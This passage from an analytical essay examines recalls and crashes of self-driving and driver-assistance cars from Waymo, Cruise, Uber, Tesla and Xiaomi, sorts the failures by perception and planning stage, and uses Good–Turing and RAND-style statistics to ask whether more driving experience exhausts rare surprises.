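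The June remedy was insufficient, but the published accounts do not show whether it helped. The cars made 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, which is nearly the same rate per day. The accounts do not give the freeway mileage for either period, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the first, so the rate per mile could have changed a great deal. For example, if the fleet drove three times as many freeway miles per day in the autumn, entries per mile fell by about 73%.

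Philip Koopman interprets the history more harshly in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He argues that a company that put safety first would have begun a serious investigation after the first entry on 11 April. He counts the floods and the school buses as the two earlier cases in which Waymo tried a quick fix and more incidents followed.

### When a person gives the instructions

Waymo's December 2025 recall concerns school buses that its cars had recognised. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights would set off again before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. Waymo mentions in the same passage that it designed the system to avoid holding up priority vehicles. This design may have contributed to the cars setting off too early.

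This remedy is also in doubt. In November NHTSA began examining whether it had worked, in a query covering nearly 3,000 cars. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The other recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Waymo, the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The company had finished updating the software on 6 November. A human driver who briefly loses sight of an officer still remembers the last signal, but the car apparently did not retain it or apply it properly, much as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed.

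Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, considers traffic breaks a more basic problem than closed lanes. No sign marks a traffic break, and a driver who has never met one could not work out what it is from the law on speed and lanes. Most drivers still slow down and stay behind the police car. The Waymo car must have detected the police car to some extent, since it tried to go round it, but it treated the car as an obstacle rather than as an instruction to slow down and stay behind.

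### Other operators and a robot in a fountain

In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had detected both halves of the bus, but it predicted the rear half's movement from the front half's, even after the front half had disappeared from view. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles after the crash.

The second case was much worse. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her before stopping. The software then classified the impact as a collision from the side and pulled towards the kerb to clear the lane. This is usually a sensible fallback, but here it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and made her injuries worse. Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that one of the car's cameras had recorded her legs throughout, but the software did not track them. Cruise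 recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay put after such a crash.

Two driver-assistance cases are more plausible examples of missed obstacles, though a human driver was responsible for the car in each. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered into the area between a motorway and an exit and hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that cushions impacts, at about 71 mph. The driver died. The NTSB found that Tesla's collision-avoidance systems did not detect the barrier and were not designed to. The camera presumably recorded it, so the failure was probably in recognition rather than sensing.

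In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 travelling at 116 km/h in China with driver assistance on reached roadworks that had closed its lane. According to Xiaomi's data, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning, and three people died. At those speeds, the car was somewhere between 60 and 120 metres from the barrier when it gave the warning. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about 103 metres with the half-second reaction and 6 m/s² braking used earlier, so the warning may have come too late.

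Xiaomi also said that the car's separate emergency braking did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals, so the closed-set problem was part of the product's specification. Six months later, the company recalled nearly 117,000 cars because their motorway assistance could fail to recognise, warn of or handle unusual situations adequately. That description is even less specific than Waymo's "and/or" about whether the system missed obstacles or misjudged them.

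Failures of indoor and delivery robots rarely leave comparable records. In 2017 a Knightscope security robot rolled down some steps into a fountain at an office complex in Washington, DC, and the company blamed wheels slipping on loose bricks. If so, the robot failed to recognise a poor surface and then went over a drop. In late 2024 a Waymo car hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at low speed in Los Angeles. Waymo said its car had correctly classified the robot as an inanimate object and braked. No investigator published a timeline for either case.

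### The failures by stage

| Case | What the system sensed | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian, 2018 | Pedestrian, for 5.6 seconds | Changing labels, wrong prediction, delayed braking | Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on |
| Tesla, crash attenuator, 2018 | No detection of the barrier | Recognition | NTSB asked NHTSA to test cars on such barriers |
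| Cruise, bus, 2023 | Both halves of the bus | Prediction | New software |
| Cruise, pedestrian, 2023 | The impact, and her legs on camera | Recognition of her position, then a harmful fallback | Cars stay put after such crashes |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | A vehicle | Prediction | New software |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | The pole, judging by its damage score | Harm rated too low, map incomplete | New score and map |
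| Waymo, gates and chains, to 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | New software |
| Xiaomi, barrier, 2025 | An obstacle, perhaps too late | Late detection or late response | Broader recall and update |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | The stopped bus | Set off too early | New software, now under query |
| Waymo, flood, April 2026 | Possibly impassable water | Slowed but drove on | Limits on where and when cars drive |
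| Waymo, Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Not disclosed | Recognition of closure signs | Closure information, then the June update |
| Waymo, Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Not disclosed, though cars passed between cones | Priority, recognition or both | June update |
| Waymo, freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Not disclosed | Recognition and avoidance of closed lanes | No driverless freeway trips |
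| Waymo, officer at a junction, 2026 | The officer, then hidden | Response to directions after losing sight of the officer | New software |

The software had detected the relevant person, object or water before it made the decisive mistake in seven of the 14 cases: Tempe, the bus, the pickup, the pole, the school buses, the flood and the officer. The Tesla barrier and the Phoenix signs are the clearest failures of recognition. The other five are mixed or undisclosed. No file establishes a pure failure of sensing, although the chains are a good candidate.

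The table is reasonable evidence that misjudgement is common, but it doesn't show what share of failures misjudgement accounts for. Nine of the 14 rows come from Waymo, which runs a very large fleet and has to file with NHTSA. A company with fewer cars, or one whose cars still have a driver to catch mistakes, could have worse software and still not appear in the table. The selection also favours events that people noticed. NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, so a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nothing may never appear in the crash data.

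The files contain no successes. If a detector finds 999 of 1,000 mattresses and the planner handles 990 of those correctly, the files will contain one missed mattress and nine misjudged ones. An engineer reading only those ten cases could not tell that both components succeed more than 99% of the time. If the detector improved, the share of misjudgements would rise even though the planner had not got worse.

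The manufacturer also writes the explanation in a recall filing. Its account is often the only informed one, because it has the logs and the engineers, but it has a legal interest in the wording. In the extreme example, Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid penalties over its reporting. Nothing comparable has come to light about Waymo's filings, which contain some frank admissions, including that its car detected the floodwater and continued.

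In its defence, Waymo also restricted its cars on the day of the flood, before any regulator required it to. It reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane entries, and it says its cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. Avoiding another vehicle can also be a good reason to leave a lane. But workers stand in closed lanes because they expect no traffic there, so 24 entries without a collision offer limited reassurance. Even if each entry carried a 5% chance of hitting someone, there would be a 29% chance that 24 independent entries hit no one.

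### What each of the five views can claim

There is a good case for measuring free space when the obstacle is solid. A rule against hitting anything solid would have stopped the car short of the utility pole, and a tracker that ignored labels could have predicted Herzberg's path. The approach might also have helped with the gates, the Tesla barrier and the towed pickup. It would help little with closed lanes or floodwater, where sensors can measure the space ahead as free.

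The files give less support to scoring how unfamiliar an object is, because cones, poles, buses and police officers are familiar, and the flooded car had already detected the water. Such a score might have helped more with the crash attenuator and perhaps the backwards pickup. In Tempe, the software kept relabelling Herzberg, and a monitor that counted label changes could have raised an alarm about two seconds before the software identified the danger. The planner would still have needed a rule for responding to the alarm, since Uber's software had in effect classified Herzberg as unknown several times.

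Those who favour more training can point out that most remedies were software updates, some of which explicitly improved recognition. Many of the problems, including those with towed pickups, poles and gates, have also not reappeared in later recalls. However, violations involving closed lanes and school buses continued after the updates, which is evidence against relying on this approach. It is unclear from the filings how much of each update was new training data and how much was hand-written rules, so they are weak evidence about training.

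A general-purpose model seems best suited to the traffic break, the ramp-closure signs and the row of cones, where the meaning of the scene matters more than its geometry. A vision-language model could plausibly describe all three correctly, though no file contains a test of this. It would also have to respond fast enough for freeway driving. It would need to be able to override the planner too, because if the cars in May recognised the roadworks but gave them too little priority, a better description would not have changed how they drove.

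The table best supports the case for designing for failure. In Uber's delayed braking, Cruise's pullover and the slow drive into floodwater, the system misused information it had or acted without information it should have obtained first. Waymo also resorted to limiting the ODD for both floods and freeways. Keeping driverless cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it also means giving up freeway service, and a company cannot exclude every road where something unforeseen might happen.

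### What companies would have to disclose

A timeline like the one for Tempe would settle most cases. It would give the time of the first sensor return, every label and its confidence, the predicted path, the options the planner compared and the moment the car responded. For the Bay Area entries, the probability that the software assigned to "this lane is closed" would be enough to resolve the "and/or". NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, and their findings could provide an independent timeline of this kind.

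Replaying the recordings would provide stronger evidence about causes. Engineers would first run the same software on the logged data to confirm that it repeats the mistake. They would then replace the output of perception with a correct description, written by people, and run the planner again. If the car then stayed out of the closed lane, the fault would lie in perception. If it still entered, they would correct the predictions as well, and any remaining failure would lie in the planner's priorities or response. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran newer software on the recorded data and reported that the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact. But Uber had changed many parts of the software, so the test could not isolate one stage.

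Regulators would also need data on the approaches to closed lanes that went well. Waymo could publish how many closed lanes its cars approached before and after the June update, how many freeway miles they drove, and how often a remote assistant intervened. An independent laboratory could then replay a random sample of approaches alongside all the failures, without the company having to publish its code. For closed lanes, engineers should prioritize detectors if correct perception prevents 20 of the 24 known entries in the replays, and the planner if it prevents only four.

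## Does more driving experience use up the surprises?

The closed-lane entries that resumed after a software update raise the more general question of how much a developer can gain by learning from mistakes. The answer depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. If there are only a few hundred, a large fleet will soon meet nearly all of them, and its developer can train on each one, as supporters of the third view recommend. But most of next year's surprises will be new if there are a hundred thousand kinds, no matter how many the developer has already fixed, and the cars will depend on the fallbacks of the fifth view.

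### Two lists with the same failure rate

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary developers. Each starts with one unsafe surprise per million miles and tests for a billion miles, so each records about 1,000 surprises.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
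| Types met in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing those types | No known limit | 1.01 million |

With the long list, each fix removes a hundred-thousandth of the problem. Even 10 billion miles, the distance Elon Musk named, would cover only about 10% of the types and raise the interval to 1.1 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that such a "heavy tail" of rare events could keep driving, failing and fixing from working.

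These numbers are assumptions, and Koopman doesn't measure how long the real list is. His best reason for expecting a long one is that ordinary things combine in many ways. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if the person is a road worker holding the pole, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round.

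Koopman's essay defines an edge case too broadly. He counts any mistake not caused by faulty equipment as an edge case, meaning something under-represented in training, so even a planner's poor choice in a familiar scene supports his argument. He accepts that developers only have to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, but he thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

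### Estimating what the log has missed

A developer cannot count the types it has never met, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that appear exactly once in a log:

chance that the next surprise is a new type ≈ types seen once / all surprises seen

If a log contains 1,000 surprises and 120 types appear only once, the chance that the next surprise will be a new type is about 12%. This is because a randomly chosen entry, had it arrived last, would have been new only if no other entry shared its type, which is true of 120 of the 1,000 entries.

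Almost no type would appear only once in Koopman's short-list case, but about 990 would in the long-list case, giving an estimate of 99%. The two developers' logs would look very different even though their failure rates are the same.

A 12% estimate also means that perfectly fixing every type in the log would make surprises 88% rarer. The value of further driving then depends on how quickly the 12% falls. The table compares two invented lists of types that both start at 12%. One has 472 equally common types. The other is infinite, and the frequency of its nth most common type is proportional to 1/n^1.43, so a few types are common and most are rare.

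| Surprises logged | Chance the next is new, short-tailed list | Chance the next is new, heavy-tailed list |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 0.02% | 8% |
| 10,000 | Under one in a billion | 6% |
| 100,000 | Effectively zero | 3% |

Little risk remains on the short-tailed list after the second thousand surprises, but on the heavy-tailed list the developer needs ten times as many surprises each time it wants to halve the remaining risk. Experience still helps there, which makes the heavy-tailed list less discouraging than Koopman's.

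An analyst could tell the two lists apart after only 1,000 surprises by also counting the types seen twice. The short-tailed list would have about 127 such types and the heavy-tailed list about 19.

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. Grouping all closed lanes together gives a lower figure than separating ramps, cones and police roadblocks. The estimate also assumes that surprises occur independently and that the world does not change. Seven cars entering the same roadworks on one day should count as one surprise, and a launch in a new city may add types that no one could have predicted from the old log.

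### Rare events are hard to learn from and hard to measure

Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so rare that ordinary driving data contain little information about them. Suppose one video clip in a million shows such an event and a network trains on batches of 1,000 clips. Only about one batch in 1,000 will contain the event, so nearly every adjustment to the network will come from uneventful driving. Even estimating how often the event happens with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 examples, or 100 million clips.

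This would be a problem even if there were only one type of surprise. Searching logs and simulating rare scenes can help by adding more examples of rare events to the training data, but only events that someone can find or imagine. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues from a simplified mathematical model that a heavy tail also slows learning. The model includes situations with several acceptable responses, which are common in driving.

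Rarity also makes safety hard to prove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a death, the probability of completing n such miles is Rⁿ. To have confidence C in the result, this must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

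n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R was 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

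Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016 no longer does. But the calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout, and Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to make a statistically confident comparison of deaths.

### The record against human drivers

The evidence on injuries is much stronger and is the best argument for experience. On its safety website, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, adjusting for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Over the 271.3 million miles, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. There were about 3 crashes in the more serious category, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

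Single-vehicle crashes, which include hitting something in the road, are the most relevant crash type for unforeseen obstacles. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 54 single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, but it had none. Human drivers also have such crashes because they speed, drink or fall asleep, so the difference doesn't measure only how well Waymo's cars handle debris.

Waymo's staff wrote these comparisons, but the crash reports are public, and a journal published an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has since made its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024.

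Companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that result is based on just two crashes.

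The study is a preprint, and its central judgement is subjective, although it counted every doubtful case as a crash, which worked against Waymo. Its funding and analysis were independent of Waymo, but the mileage data came from the company, and two of the researchers had worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist for such comparisons. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also had reservations because the cars keep to mapped urban roads and catastrophic crashes are rare. Neither comparison includes freeways, where the closed-lane entries happened.

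A low crash rate does not show that experience produced it, so the trend matters too. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate at 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, but the first year had only 16 crashes, so the fall could be chance. The totals on Waymo's website are a better clue. A statistical example there uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, apparently an earlier total, and the current total is about 80 in 271.3 million. If Waymo counted both the same way, the later 200 million miles had about 46 airbag crashes, less than half the earlier rate per mile. A different mix of cities could explain some of the drop, but it is probably too large to be chance.

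### How crashes can fall while surprises continue

Most crashes by human drivers have ordinary causes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes and distraction to 10%. A car that avoids these causes can therefore have far fewer crashes than human drivers, even if it handles strange events badly.

Road debris is an example of how little such events contribute to the total. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023, with about 5,500 injuries and 72 deaths. The researchers read 901 Michigan crash reports to see how many suspected debris crashes actually involved debris, then applied the percentages to national data. The foundation advises against comparing the results with its estimates for 2011 to 2014 because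 the methods differ.

Human drivers have about one reported debris crash per 60 million miles, which is under 1% of all their reported crashes. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have included about five debris crashes and, on average, half an injury. If Waymo's cars had been ten times as likely as human drivers to have a debris crash that injured someone, there would have been about four more injuries, and Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still have rounded to 82%.

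The types of debris partly support both sides. Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, were involved in 29% of the crashes, so training on tyres alone could help with many of them. Another 19% involved cargo as varied as sofas, kayaks and barbecue grills, and in 21% the report did not identify the object. Recognising the debris is also only part of the task, since nearly half of the deaths occurred after a driver tried to avoid it, usually by swerving.

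Many surprises never appear in crash statistics. Teoh and colleagues left out incidents they did not consider crashes, such as running over small debris or being struck by a parking gate's arm. This was right for a comparison with human drivers, but it removed evidence about unforeseen obstacles. Koopman and Widen (2024) make a similar point about robotaxis that stop to avoid a crash and then block emergency crews. The entries into closed lanes would not be counted as collisions either.

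Surprises also become more visible as a fleet grows. If a fleet halves its rate of surprises per mile but drives four times as far, the public will hear of twice as many. An average over years of normal driving is also a poor guide to a day like the San Francisco blackout. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that a 98% success rate is not good enough for 1,000 cars, because 20 would be in trouble at once.

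### What the failed closed-lane remedy adds

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the June update, which is evidence that one round of fixes may not be enough. However, Waymo had already logged this type of surprise, so the recurrence does not show that there are many types. It fits better with Koopman's separate warning that retraining may not fix a known problem. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad driving behavior harder to correct.

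One case also proves little because people notice the remedies that fail. If a company issues ten remedies and each independently has a 90% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fail, so even a company whose fixes usually work will probably have a failure. The size of the failure is also uncertain. According to NHTSA's file on the June recall, Waymo also considered "other events" before restricting its cars, but the file doesn't describe them.

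### The data that would settle it

Companies would need to publish a log of surprises as well as crashes. Each entry would record the type of surprise, the date, place and software version, and whether the car handled it. The log would have to include successes, because otherwise a type would disappear from it once the developer had fixed the problem, and the Good–Turing estimate would be wrong. Requests for remote assistance would be a convenient starting point, but they would miss cases where the system made a mistake with high confidence. Independent reviewers would therefore also have to check a random sample of ordinary driving.

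An outside body should define the types of surprise before seeing the data, and count a surprise that affects several cars at one site as a single event. The companies would then report how many surprises per million miles were new and how many repeated a type they had supposedly fixed. They should report figures for cities where the cars have driven for years separately from those for new cities, because expansion could otherwise hide progress in the old ones.

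Calculating a crash rate also requires public mileage data. Teoh and colleagues could calculate one only for Waymo, because other companies released little or no mileage. They want every company to report its miles by month, place and mode of operation, and NHTSA to keep one clear record per crash. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

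The two sides would predict clearly different results from such a log. If a company had already recorded 10,000 surprises in cities it knows well, the next 1,000 should include no new types on the short-tailed list above and about 60 on the heavy-tailed list. If new types had almost stopped appearing and repeats after a fix were rare, developers would have good reason to rely on more driving and training. If new types still appeared at nearly the same rate per mile, developers would do better to spend the money on fallbacks and remote assistance.
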